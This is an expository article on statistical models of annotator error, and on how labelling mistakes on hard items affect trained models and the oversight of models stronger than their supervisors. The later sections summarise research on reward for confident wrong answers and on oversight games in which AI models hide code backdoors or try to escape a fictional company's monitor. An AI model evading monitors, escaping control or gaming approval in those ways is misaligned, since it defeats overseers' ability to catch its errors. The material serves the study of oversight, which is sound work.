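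Wullschleger and colleagues tested the estimates of ability and difficulty by fitting each model again with the true labels supplied and comparing the two sets of estimates. Abilities agreed well on every dataset except CIFAR-10N. Difficulties agreed less well and less consistently, and discriminations were harder still to recover. The guessing floor was the hardest to recover, which is unsurprising because it is difficult to estimate even from marked exams.

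These correlations probably overstate how well difficulty can be recovered on the items that matter most. The two fits use the same votes and differ only where the estimated label is wrong or uncertain. Majority vote was right on between 70% and 99% of the items in these datasets, so both fits used nearly the same information for most items. The correlation over a whole dataset can therefore be high even if the difficulty estimates have large errors on the minority of items that most labellers got wrong.

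### When shared mistakes look like easy items

All these models infer an item's difficulty mainly from how much annotators disagree about it. Wullschleger and colleagues' method uses the variance of an item's votes as its initial estimate of difficulty, so unanimous items start out as the easiest. This works when people who find an item hard give different answers, but not when they give the same wrong answer.

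Suppose five equally good annotators label 100 items from two equally common classes. Most items are clear. Ten are blurred, so the annotators can only guess, and ten are misleading, so nearly everyone chooses the wrong class. Given the type of item, the annotators' errors are independent.

| | Clear | Blurred | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| One annotator is right | 95% | 50% | 5% |
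| Two annotators agree | 90.5% | 50% | 90.5% |
| All five agree | 77.4% | 6.3% | 77.4% |
| Majority vote is right | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

The votes on a misleading item look exactly like the votes on a clear item of the other class. If the annotators have an ability of 1 in GLAD, a β of about 2.9 fits the clear and misleading items equally well. The model's estimate of the annotators' accuracy on the misleading items would then be 95%, when it is actually 5%. No other method could separate the two groups from these votes alone.

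The model would assign some of its highest probabilities to wrong labels. With a β of 2.9, it gives odds of about 2.5 million to one that a unanimous vote is correct. In this batch, about 11% of the unanimous votes are wrong, and nearly all of these errors are on misleading items. Majority vote gets about 15 items wrong in total. If a manager sent every item with a three-to-two split to an expert, the expert would correct about three of those errors and would probably see none of the misleading items.

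Shared mistakes also distort the estimates of ability. A sixth annotator might be right on every clear and misleading item and guess only on the blurred ones. This person's true accuracy would be 95%, compared with 81.5% for the others. But they would agree with the majority on only 85% of items, while another ordinary annotator would agree on about 90%, so ranking annotators by agreement would put the best one last. Wullschleger and colleagues similarly warn that the models may underrate people who hold valid minority views.

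A model can sometimes label a misleading item correctly, despite the majority vote, if it already has high ability estimates for the dissenters. Suppose four annotators with an ability of 0 report decay in an X-ray and a fifth, with an ability of 3, reports none. Carpenter's model offers two simple explanations for these votes. The tooth may be decayed and the X-ray easy, with a difficulty of −2, in which case the best annotator made a very unlikely mistake. Or the tooth may be healthy and the X-ray hard, with a difficulty of 2, in which case only the best annotator was right. The votes are about 110 times as probable under the second explanation.

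A model can recover the correct label this way only if someone labels the misleading item correctly and has labelled enough ordinary items to reveal their ability. If the best annotators make the same mistake as everyone else, their votes only strengthen the wrong label.

### Different explanations that fit the same labels

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if enough data would determine a single set of values for its parameters. Without an answer key, annotation models are identifiable only if they include further assumptions.

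If one person labels 30% of X-rays as showing decay, perhaps 30% do and the person is always right, or perhaps 25% do and the person is right 90% of the time on both classes, which also gives 30% positive labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* proves that a single annotator's labels are generally compatible with infinitely many such combinations, even when the features of the items are known. Two annotators are generally not enough to determine the correct combination either.

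Adding annotators does not remove the *label-flip symmetry*, which is the item response version of the two opposite solutions in the Dawid–Skene model. Suppose an annotator with an ability of 1 reports decay in an X-ray with a difficulty of −1. If the tooth is decayed, the Rasch model gives an 88% chance of this label. The label is equally likely if the tooth is healthy and both numbers change sign. With an ability of −1 and a difficulty of 1, the annotator has a 12% chance of being right, and so an 88% chance of reporting decay.

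Wullschleger and colleagues show that the same reversal applies to a whole dataset in the one- and two-parameter models. Reversing every true label, ability and difficulty leaves the probability of the observed labels unchanged. In GLAD, reversing the labels and abilities is enough, because β is always positive. With a guessing floor, the symmetry is no longer exact, because accuracy cannot fall below the floor.

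Starting from the majority vote usually avoids the reversed solution, as it does in the Dawid–Skene model. GLAD's assumption that most abilities are positive has a similar effect. Han and colleagues require every annotator's sensitivity and specificity at a difficulty of 0 to add up to more than 100%. All these remedies rely on people being right more often than wrong overall, which is a reasonable assumption for most projects.

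The same ambiguity can affect individual items, and the usual remedies do little to resolve it. For example, five annotators who each have an ability of 1 might label a dental X-ray, with nearly all of them reporting decay. In a Rasch-type model, the tooth may be decayed and the X-ray's difficulty −1.9, which gives each annotator a 95% chance of being right. Or the tooth may be healthy and the difficulty 3.9, which gives each a 5% chance. Both explanations give the observed votes the same probability.

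The model's choice between them therefore depends on its prior assumptions. Han and colleagues assume that difficulties follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes difficulties near −1.9 about 360 times as common as difficulties near 3.9, so the model classifies the X-ray as easy and showing decay. That is reasonable when misleading items are rare, but the votes on this item don't favour it, and the model's confidence depends on an assumption about how common misleading items are.

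GLAD doesn't face this choice, because it cannot represent an item that fools a competent crowd.

### What a few expert-checked items can repair

Expert-checked items are a very effective way to resolve the label-flip symmetry for a whole dataset. Paun and colleagues used about five items per class to match the estimated classes to the real labels. So few are enough because the reversed solution gets almost every label wrong.

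Checked items can also improve the estimates of ability. Whitehill and colleagues "clamp" an item by setting GLAD's prior so that one label is almost certain, then estimate everything else as usual. If the checked items include some misleading ones, the ability estimates rise for annotators who labelled those correctly. In the batch of 100 items, the gap in true accuracy between the best annotator and an ordinary one is 13.5 percentage points. With about 50 checked items, that gap would be a little over twice its standard error, so five items per class would be far too few for this purpose.

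Checking a random sample can reveal that shared mistakes exist, provided the sample includes items on which everyone agreed. If 11% of unanimous labels are wrong, an expert who checks 30 of them at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake. Checking only disputed items would make the labels look much more accurate, because it would rarely include the misleading items.

Finding one misleading X-ray does not identify the others, because these models give each item its own difficulty and do not represent whether two X-rays are misleading for the same reason. To use one item's difficulty to predict another's, a model needs information about the items. Han and colleagues suggest using known features to help predict difficulty, such as the length of a sentence or the time since a patient's last check-up. This can work only if the features capture what misled people, and sentence length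 gave almost no information about errors on Chew and colleagues' sentence pairs.

Good estimates of annotators' ability are not enough either, because an annotator's average accuracy does not show which items they will get wrong. Singer and colleagues estimated annotators' reliability from items with known labels, then used those estimates to label the remaining items. On datasets where one class was much rarer than the other, these methods found fewer of the rare items than CC-Rasch, which used no true labels. CC-Rasch's tendency to raise false alarms probably explains part of its advantage.

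If an item misleads the expert as well as the crowd, the expert will confirm the wrong label, and clamping will then push the model's probability for that label close to 1. The estimated accuracy of anyone who gave the right answer will also fall.

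## What errors on hard items do to a model trained on the labels

Developers cannot find every wrong label, so some remain in the training data. Their effect on the model depends on which items are mislabelled as well as how many.

The two annotators from the first example, who are both right 85% of the time, show how large the difference can be. Suppose that each labels a very large collection with the same mix of four easy items to every hard one, and that their errors are random within each kind of item. The first annotator is equally accurate on both kinds, so a student trained on those labels can approach 100% accuracy. The second gets most of the hard items wrong, so a student trained on those labels learns the wrong answers to the hard items and approaches 80%, which is below the annotator's own 85%.

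A model that can learn a different answer for each kind of item makes the fewest training errors by giving the most common label among items that look alike to it. Labelling errors therefore only slow its learning if they affect fewer than half of those items, but it learns the errors that affect more than half.

### The one-half threshold and the cost of errors

*Learning from Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1987) introduced a simple model of uniform noise and showed that learning is still possible if the error rate is below one half.

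One formula describes the effect of errors on two-choice labels. Let p be the probability that the correct label for a certain kind of item is "yes", and let q be the error rate. The probability that the training data give such an item the label "yes" is then

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)(p − 1/2)

An error rate of q therefore multiplies the correct label's lead by 1 − 2q. An error rate of 15% leaves 70% of the lead, and an error rate of 45% leaves 10%. At 50% the labels carry no information, and above 50% the wrong label is more common.

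Detecting a lead one tenth the size takes 100 times as many labels, because random variation in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2q)<sup>2</sup>.

| Error rate | Labels needed, relative to error-free labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 15% | 2 |
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |
| 49% | 2,500 |

*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* proves that this many labels, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn any class of rules of limited complexity under uniform noise. In general, no method can do much better.

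When the error rate depends on difficulty, so does the number of extra labels a student needs to make up for the errors. An annotator who is right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones has an average accuracy of 87% on the four-to-one mix of easy and hard items. A student then needs about 1.2 times the error-free number of labels to learn the easy items, but 100 times as many to learn the hard ones. If the same number of errors were spread evenly across all items, it would need about 1.8 times as many for both. With a limited number of labels, the student could therefore do very well on the easy items while still guessing on the hard ones, unless something it learns from the easy items also applies to the hard ones.

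### Error rates that vary between items

Under *Massart noise*, the chance of a wrong label can vary from item to item but never exceeds a fixed bound of at most one half. The definition in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) allows an adversary to choose the rates within that bound. Difficulty-dependent error is Massart noise if annotators do at least as well as chance on every item. In GLAD, every annotator with positive ability meets this condition, but the Rasch model allows accuracy to fall below chance.

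Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that the most accurate classifier on the noisy labels is also the most accurate on the true labels, even when hard items are mislabelled more often. The proof assumes that the error rate on every item is below one half and does not depend on which label is correct.

They also showed that the student's excess error on the true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2q<sub>max</sub>) times its excess error on the noisy ones, where q<sub>max</sub> is the highest error rate on any item. If q<sub>max</sub> is 45%, the factor is 10. On an item with that error rate, the right answer matches the noisy label 55% of the time and the wrong answer 45% of the time. A student that gives the wrong answer on such items loses only 10 percentage points of measured accuracy on them, although its true accuracy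 on them falls from 100% to zero. A developer who tests the student on similar noisy labels may hardly notice the drop.

The theorem requires a flexible student and applies only to plain accuracy, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. A dentist might instead want to flag every tooth with more than a 20% chance of decay. The matching cut-off on the noisy labels is 26% if 10% of the labels for similar teeth are wrong, and 38% if 30% are wrong. The student therefore cannot apply the right cut-off without knowing the error rate for each kind of X-ray. Menon and colleagues show that this problem arises with every cut-off except 50%. Label noise does less harm to a ranking of the teeth from most to least likely to be decayed. The order can still be right if errors are most common on the most uncertain cases and become rarer towards the clear ones.

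Even with enough labels, a computer may not be able to find the best rule in a reasonable time. Much of the research on this problem concerns *halfspaces*, rules that separate two classes with a straight boundary. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness*, researchers long did not know whether any fast algorithm could guarantee an error rate of even 49% when each label had at most a 1% chance of being wrong. An algorithm from 2019 guarantees an error rate close to the upper limit on that chance, but this is little help when labelling errors are concentrated on hard items. If a few items are mislabelled 45% of the time and the rest almost never, the guaranteed error rate is still only about 45%.

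The results are better when a clear gap separates the classes. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) explains that learning then takes essentially as many labels as it would without errors, provided the bound on the error rate is well below one half. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) is subtitled "Massart is No Harder than Random". These guarantees cover the worst case for simple rules, and neural networks may do better or worse in practice.

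If the error rate on some items can exceed one half, average accuracy guarantees much less. An annotator with an average error rate of 15% could be wrong just over half the time on almost 30% of the items and make no errors on the rest. A flexible student with unlimited data would then be wrong on almost 30% of items, about twice as often as the annotator. More generally, *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that when the error rate can depend on both the item and its label, no method can rule out an excess error proportional to the average noise rate, unless it has some correct labels or can make strong assumptions about the data.

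### Errors that the student can predict

The theory so far treats labelling errors as random. But a supervisor that is a fixed model gives the same answer every time it sees an item, so its error rate on that item is either 0% or 100%. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) therefore argues that standard noise models do not suit this kind of supervision. A student model can still average out these errors if it finds no pattern in them, but it can copy them if it can recognise the items on which they occur.

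Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their paper on weak supervisors and strong students. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the students could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor's answers. Students trained on the supervisors' labels were not much more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with those labels more often than the labels were right.

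The researchers then replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, and students became substantially more accurate than their labels. When they added random errors to a supervisor's own, students recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, averaging out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

A second experiment used the usual language tasks. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but put the errors on different items:

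- the items that a weak model got wrong
- items chosen at random
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the items on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the items that this strong model got right with the most confidence

Students generalised very differently across the label sets, although every set had the same accuracy. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training and did not learn the errors. With a weak model's errors, they often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. With errors on the longest prompts, they began copying much sooner.

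The one-half threshold helps to explain why random errors and errors on long prompts have different effects. Random flips leave most labels correct among both long and short prompts. Flipping the labels of only the longest prompts makes every label in that group wrong. Length is easy for a student to detect, so the student can fit these labels by learning to reverse its answer when the prompt is long.

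None of these sets reproduces human error. Burns and colleagues point out that it is easy to choose errors that generalise well, such as random ones, but that doing so doesn't match the situation they want to study. The weak model's errors are probably the closest to a human supervisor's.

Burns and colleagues also made the weak model's answers trivial to copy by stating them in the prompts, then asking for the student's own answer. The average student closed 0.2% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With a training method that rewards confident answers, the student closed about 5% of the gap, compared with about 80% on the original tasks. The test is extreme, but a very capable student might become good at predicting its human supervisors' answers without a hint.

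### Medical images labelled by a model

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, tested the same contrast on medical images. They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures and their captions, to label small images of lymph-node tissue as showing cancer or not, and it was wrong on 27.2% of them. For comparison, they flipped the same share of the correct labels at random. They then trained student models on 50,000 labels of one kind or the other, together with a varying number of expert labels.

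The next table gives each student's AUC, the chance that it scores a random image with cancer higher than a random image without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Expert labels | Expert labels only | Plus labels with BiomedCLIP's errors | Plus labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

BiomedCLIP's labels helped a lot when the student had only 10 expert labels, but did harm when it had 1,000. Labels with random errors helped in all three cases. BiomedCLIP's errors also affected more flexible students. Six networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters, trained mostly on BiomedCLIP labels, all reached AUCs between 0.84 and 0.87.

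Even random errors did more harm here than the formula predicts. 50,000 labels with a 27.2% error rate should be worth about 10,000 correct ones, but training on them gave an AUC between those for 1,000 and 5,000 expert labels alone.

The type of task also mattered in the two other collections. On photographs of skin lesions, student models did 0.08 to 0.20 worse with BiomedCLIP's errors than with random ones. But BiomedCLIP judged only whether a lesion was malignant, while the student models had to distinguish eight diagnoses, so some of the loss comes from detail missing from its labels. On chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP's errors were less harmful than random ones, by about 0.03 to 0.04.

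The chest X-ray result arises because many of the findings are rare. If 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a certain condition, flipping 28% of the labels at random leaves about 14 correct positive labels and about 270 false ones. BiomedCLIP classified X-rays only by whether they looked abnormal, but abnormal X-rays are more likely to show any given condition. Its labels therefore kept some useful information that random flips nearly obscured. Xu, James and Ryu did not measure how hard the images were for people, so their results concern systematic errors in general rather than errors on hard items.

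A developer cannot always tell from the labels whether a supervisor's errors will average out. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the items, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, and only the unknown true answers differ. The student is more accurate than its supervisor in one situation and less accurate in the other. No method can distinguish the two situations without some true labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

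### How a student can learn hard patterns from easy labels

Students often outperform their supervisors even when the supervisors' errors are systematic. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) attributes this to items that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. Because the supervisor labels these items correctly, the student can learn which label goes with the hard pattern, then use that pattern to label items that lack the easy one.

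Suppose a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative by plain words such as "awful" and "wonderful", and picks a label at random when it finds none. The student can also recognise the complaint "I want my two hours back". Of 100 reviews with this complaint, all negative, 40 also contain a plain negative word, and the supervisor labels 95% of these correctly. It guesses on the other 60 and gets about half right, so about 68 of the 100 labels are correct. The student can therefore learn to label reviews with the complaint negative, even where the supervisor guessed.

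The number of labels the student needs depends heavily on how many reviews contain both patterns. If only 5 of the 100 also contained a plain negative word, about 52 of the labels would be correct. By the formula for the number of labels required, the student would need about 500 times as many as it would without errors, compared with about 8 times in the original example.

The explanation also works best when the supervisor does no worse than guessing on the hard items, which here are the 60 reviews without a plain word. If those reviews misled it, so that it labelled only 20% of them correctly, exactly 50 of the 100 labels would be correct, and a student that gave the complaint the same meaning in every review would learn nothing about it.

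Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 language datasets, with a small Qwen model as the supervisor and a classifier built on the larger Llama 3 8B as the student. Because they could not observe the patterns directly, they assumed that items on which the supervisor had little confidence contained only hard patterns, and that similar items on which it was confident contained both. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of items that seemed to contain both patterns. Some students did worse than their supervisors when there were few such items, and some came close to a student trained on true labels when there were many. These results support the explanation but do not rule out others, because the method of finding the items is imprecise and a dataset with few of them also left less data to train on.

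Shin and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew which patterns each item contained. They started with 100 items that had only the easy pattern and 100 that had only the hard one, then added items with both. The student's largest gains over the supervisor came on the items with only the hard pattern.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically, in a simple model, that a student can learn a task's easy features from its supervisor while relying on its earlier, broader training for hard features that the supervisor cannot capture. The student therefore doesn't have to learn everything about the hard items from the supervisor's labels.

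Lang and colleagues give a more general condition. A student corrects its supervisor's errors when it cannot reproduce them without making other mistakes. This can happen if many wrongly labelled items resemble correctly labelled ones and the student tends to give similar items the same answer.

They tried this on film reviews with a weak supervisor, a rule that compared how often the words "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. Among the negative reviews it labelled, the rule was wrong on 11% and a student trained on its labels was wrong on 4%. Among the positive reviews it labelled, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%. These are the student's worst results in five training runs. Using paraphrases, the researchers estimated that wrongly and correctly labelled reviews were more closely connected among negative reviews, where the student corrected errors, than among positive ones,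 where it did not.

### Damage to easy items

Errors on hard items can also make a student worse at easy ones. In the simulation by Shin and colleagues, students trained with few items containing both patterns did worse than their supervisor even on items with only the easy pattern, because the nearly random labels on the hard items interfered with learning that pattern. This loss mostly disappeared when the training set included more items with both patterns.

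Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, had argued on theoretical grounds that hard items can cause this kind of damage. They assumed that annotators agree on easy items but label hard ones independently at random, with a bias that can differ between annotators. They defined *hard case bias* as the share of easy test items that a model trained on the labels gets wrong because of hard items in its training data.

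They first considered a model that finds the straight boundary with the fewest training errors. In their worst case, the hard items lie in a band near the true boundary, with a few easy items between the band and that boundary. If the random labels on the hard items happen to favour one class, the model can reduce its training errors by moving its boundary to the far side of the band, but it then gets those easy items wrong.

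The possible damage depends on how unevenly the coin flips fall. With 10,000 training items, of which 1,500 are hard, one label could plausibly outnumber the other by about 77 among the hard items. Moving the boundary could therefore help the model match more labels overall even if it misclassified about 77 of the 8,500 easy items, or roughly 1%. This share is inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size, so with a million items it would be about 0.1%.

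More data may not help with a different training method. The voted perceptron, an algorithm then widely used in language processing, moves its boundary whenever it misclassifies a training item and makes predictions by a vote of all the boundaries it has used. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov place the hard items far from the true boundary, all on one side. Each hard item that the algorithm misclassifies moves the boundary a long way towards that item, past many easy items. In their simplified model of the algorithm, a fixed share of easy items stays misclassified however large the dataset becomes.

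These are worst cases, and the result for the voted perceptron assumes that the boundary never changes its angle. They are consistent with Menon and colleagues' theorem, which requires a flexible student. A student limited to one straight boundary uses it for both easy and hard items, so errors on the hard items can change its predictions on the easy ones. A more flexible student could in principle learn the two groups separately, given enough data.

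### A test with random errors near the boundary

In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) found no consistent extra harm from errors on hard items in *active learning*, where the model being trained selects which items the annotator labels next. A common strategy is to select the items for which the model's predictions are least certain. If these are also the hardest items for the annotator, the model will be trained on more wrong labels than if the items had been selected at random.

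Uy used three small two-class datasets with numerical features, covering breast tumours, banknotes and gamma-ray telescope signals. On each, Uy trained a logistic regression, which learns a straight boundary. Training started with 20 correct labels and then added 100 more that could contain artificial errors. To measure difficulty, Uy trained a separate model on clean labels and counted items near its boundary as hard. The chance of an error rose with difficulty but stayed below 45% on every item, and the average error rate ranged from 2.5% to 30%.

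On the breast tumour data, errors concentrated on hard items reduced the advantage of active learning more than uniform noise did. The extra loss was clear at six of the eight error rates, where it was about 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. The other two datasets showed no such pattern. The active learner could have lost more simply because it had collected more wrong labels, so Uy then raised the rate of uniform noise until the average share of collected labels that were wrong was about the same under both kinds of noise.

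Once the shares matched, none of the 24 comparisons showed reliable extra harm from errors on hard items. In two comparisons on the telescope data, students were clearly more accurate, by 1.4 and 1.9 percentage points, when the errors fell on hard items than when they were uniform.

Part of this may be because, in logistic regression, a wrong label far from the boundary affects the boundary more than one close to it, and uniform noise puts more errors far away. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov's worst case for the voted perceptron also depended on hard items being far from the boundary. Uy does not identify the cause, and the model used to measure difficulty had a different boundary from the student's.

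The study is evidence against the claim that errors on hard items always do more harm than the same number of random errors, but it does not show that the two are equally harmful. At the two lowest error rates on the breast tumour data, the estimates suggested that errors on hard items did more harm, but the evidence was too weak to confirm this after correction for the number of tests. Uy also measured accuracy over all test items, which could hide a loss of accuracy on the hard ones.

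These results also do not conflict with those of Burns and colleagues. Uy's errors were random, and the error rate stayed below one half on every item, so the theory predicts that a flexible student with enough labels would average them out. Burns and colleagues' students copied errors when the labels were always wrong on a group of items that the students could recognise. Uy did not test such errors, which we should expect when an item misleads most annotators in the same way.

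## Why errors on hard items matter most when overseeing a stronger model

Errors on hard items do not always harm a student more than the same number of random errors, as Uy's experiments show. They matter more when the student is better at the task than its supervisors, because the two then differ mainly on items that the supervisors find hard. The argument has three steps:

1. A stronger model's advantage over people comes mostly from items that people often get wrong. Where people are right 99% of the time, no model can beat them by more than one percentage point.
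2. People's labels are least informative on those same items. If people are right only slightly more than half the time on a two-choice item, a label hardly changes the odds between the two answers.
3. Easy items usually outnumber hard ones, so they dominate a supervisor's average accuracy. The average therefore overstates the quality of oversight on the items where the model has most to add.

The third step depends on the mix of items, and all three use difficulty for people.

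### A person and a model on the same items

Suppose a person and a model answer two-choice items, and both follow the three-parameter item response model with a guessing floor of one half and a discrimination of 1:

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The person has an ability of 0 and the model an ability of 3. Their errors are independent at each level of difficulty. The last column shows how much of the model's overall advantage comes from each level.

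| Difficulty | Share of items | Person is right | Model is right | Share of the model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 40% | 99% | 99.95% | 4% |
| −2 | 30% | 94% | 99.7% | 19% |
| 0 | 15% | 75% | 98% | 37% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 87% | 34% |
| 4 | 5% | 51% | 63% | 7% |

The person's average accuracy is 87% and the model's is 96%. On the hardest 15% of items, the person's accuracy falls to 54%. Items with a difficulty of 0 or more make up 30% of the batch but account for 78% of the model's advantage.

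The model's advantage is small on the very hardest items because the model is often wrong there too. The advantage is largest at a difficulty of 1.5, halfway between the two abilities, so the peak moves towards harder items as the model improves. The hardest 15% of items account for 40% of the advantage when the model's ability is 3, and 50% when it is 5.

A hypothetical *uniform supervisor* is right 87% of the time on items of every difficulty. The person in the table, the *ordinary supervisor*, would get the same score on a test of average accuracy.

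### Training on the labels

At a difficulty of 2, the ordinary supervisor's error rate is 44%, so by the formula for random errors, a student needs about 70 times as many labels as it would if they had no errors. At a difficulty of 4, it needs about 3,100 times as many. With the uniform supervisor, it needs 1.8 times as many at every difficulty.

These figures apply to a student that has to learn the answers from the labels. A strong model may already be able to solve the hard items, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues base their hopes for weak supervision on this possibility. Easy items may be enough to indicate the task, but the labels on hard items still affect how much training rewards correct answers.

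Suppose developers reward the model whenever the supervisor approves its answer. At a difficulty of 2, the ordinary supervisor approves a right answer 56% of the time and a wrong one 44% of the time, so being right raises the approval rate by 12 percentage points. If a confident tone raised it by 15 points, a confident wrong answer would be approved more often than a right answer without that tone. With the uniform supervisor, being right raises the approval rate by 74 points, so tone would matter much less.

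*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about using AI agents to do safety research. Training on human approval rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, so the errors that remain are mostly the kinds reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, the independence assumed in the example is too optimistic, because the model's errors would fall on the items where the person is also wrong.

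### Scoring the model against the labels

Developers also use human labels as an answer key. At a difficulty of 2, the model is right 87% of the time but agrees with the ordinary supervisor's labels only 54% of the time. The model and the supervisor agree when both are right (48%) or both are wrong (6%). A perfect model would score 56% against these labels, and a model only as accurate as the supervisor would score 51%.

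The next table gives the scores on the whole batch.

| | True accuracy | Score against the ordinary supervisor | Score against the uniform supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with an ability of 0 | 87.2% | 82.9% | 77.7% |
| Model with an ability of 3 | 96.4% | 86.8% | 84.5% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 87.2% | 87.2% |

The stronger model scores higher against the ordinary supervisor's labels than against the uniform supervisor's, but the ordinary supervisor's labels make its remaining errors much harder to detect. The model is 3.6 percentage points less accurate than a perfect one. Measured against the ordinary supervisor's labels, that gap is only 0.5 points, compared with 2.7 against the uniform supervisor's, because 87% of the model's errors are on the hardest 15% of items, where the ordinary supervisor's labels are nearly random.

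More test items can make up for this, but the number needed can be much larger. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish the model from a perfect one at a difficulty of 2 by testing both on the same items. For the difference in scores to be twice its standard error, the developer needs about 50 items labelled by the uniform supervisor or about 2,100 labelled by the ordinary one.

More items do not help if hard items mislead people. If the supervisor were right only 40% of the time at this level, the labels would rank the models in reverse order: a perfect model would score 40%, the model that is right 87% of the time would score 43%, and one that is right 56% of the time would score 49%.

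### Settling disagreements

When the person and the model disagree about a two-choice item, exactly one of them is right. In the example, they disagree on 13% of items, and the model is right in 84% of those cases. A developer who always sided with the person would lose the model's entire advantage in accuracy, but the person's review would be pointless if the model's answer always stood. Ideally, the developer would side with the person only when the person's objection made it likely that the model was wrong.

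By Bayes' rule, a person's objection to the model's answer divides the odds that the model is right by the odds that the person is right. How much the objection should change the developer's mind therefore depends on how likely the person is to be right on that item.

| Difficulty | Chance that the model is right, before any objection | After the ordinary supervisor objects | After the uniform supervisor objects |
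|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| 2 | 87% | 84% | 48% |
| 4 | 63% | 63% | 20% |

On the hardest items, the uniform supervisor is more accurate than the model, so this supervisor's objection should override the model's answer. An objection from the ordinary supervisor on these items is almost no evidence that the model is wrong.

The same difference appears when the supervisor reviews every answer. A reviewer catches a share of the model's errors equal to the reviewer's accuracy on the items the model gets wrong, not on all items. The uniform supervisor catches 87% of the errors, and the ordinary one catches 57%. Of the errors the ordinary supervisor misses, 94% are on the hardest 15% of items. At a difficulty of 4, the answers this supervisor approves are wrong 36% of the time.

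Real data show a similar gap between average accuracy and the ability to catch errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a majority vote of lay participants was right on 49.9% of items and the model GPT-5-mini on 68.9%. The majority vote was right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, or only about 29% of the model's errors. Choosing between the two by their confidence raised accuracy to just 69.3%, partly because the model was often as confident when wrong as when right. Experts might have caught more of the model's errors, and a newer model would have made fewer.

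### How success falls with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. Language models played both parts in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
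- In Debate, a judge reads two models' arguments for opposite answers and picks one.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues used the results to calculate separate Elo ratings for each model as Guard and as Houdini, then compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between chatbots' replies. In the Elo formula, Houdini's rating has the same role as a puzzle's rating in chess or an item's difficulty in the Rasch model, so a stronger opponent corresponds to a harder item.

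They also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If neither side has a built-in advantage, a Guard beats a Houdini rated 400 points higher 9% of the time. If that gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. Small steps help when the game favours the Guard at equal strength, because each step can then be nearly certain to succeed.

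Engels and colleagues estimated the chance that oversight succeeds when Houdini is 400 general Elo points stronger than the first Guard, using the best number of steps for each game. The chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and it generally fell further as the gap grew. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

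The effect of ability differed between games. In Debate, stronger judges did better on the main dataset, but stronger debaters were no more likely to win. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped Houdini more than the Guard, but only because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Among backdoors that worked, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect.

The 400-point figures are extrapolations from lines fitted to single games, and they assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The games also differ a lot from real oversight. Many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, and a model that describes an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. The study gives stronger evidence that success depends on the ability gap and the task design than it gives for any particular percentage.

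### When checking is easier than solving

A supervisor may be able to judge an answer without solving the item, as when checking the solution to an anagram. In the worked example, if items with a difficulty of 2 for solving had a difficulty of −2 for checking, the person would judge 94% of them correctly instead of 56%.

This objection holds for tasks like anagrams, so the argument applies only to items that are hard to check. In the human checking studies, people accepted wrong answers even to many items that seemed easy.

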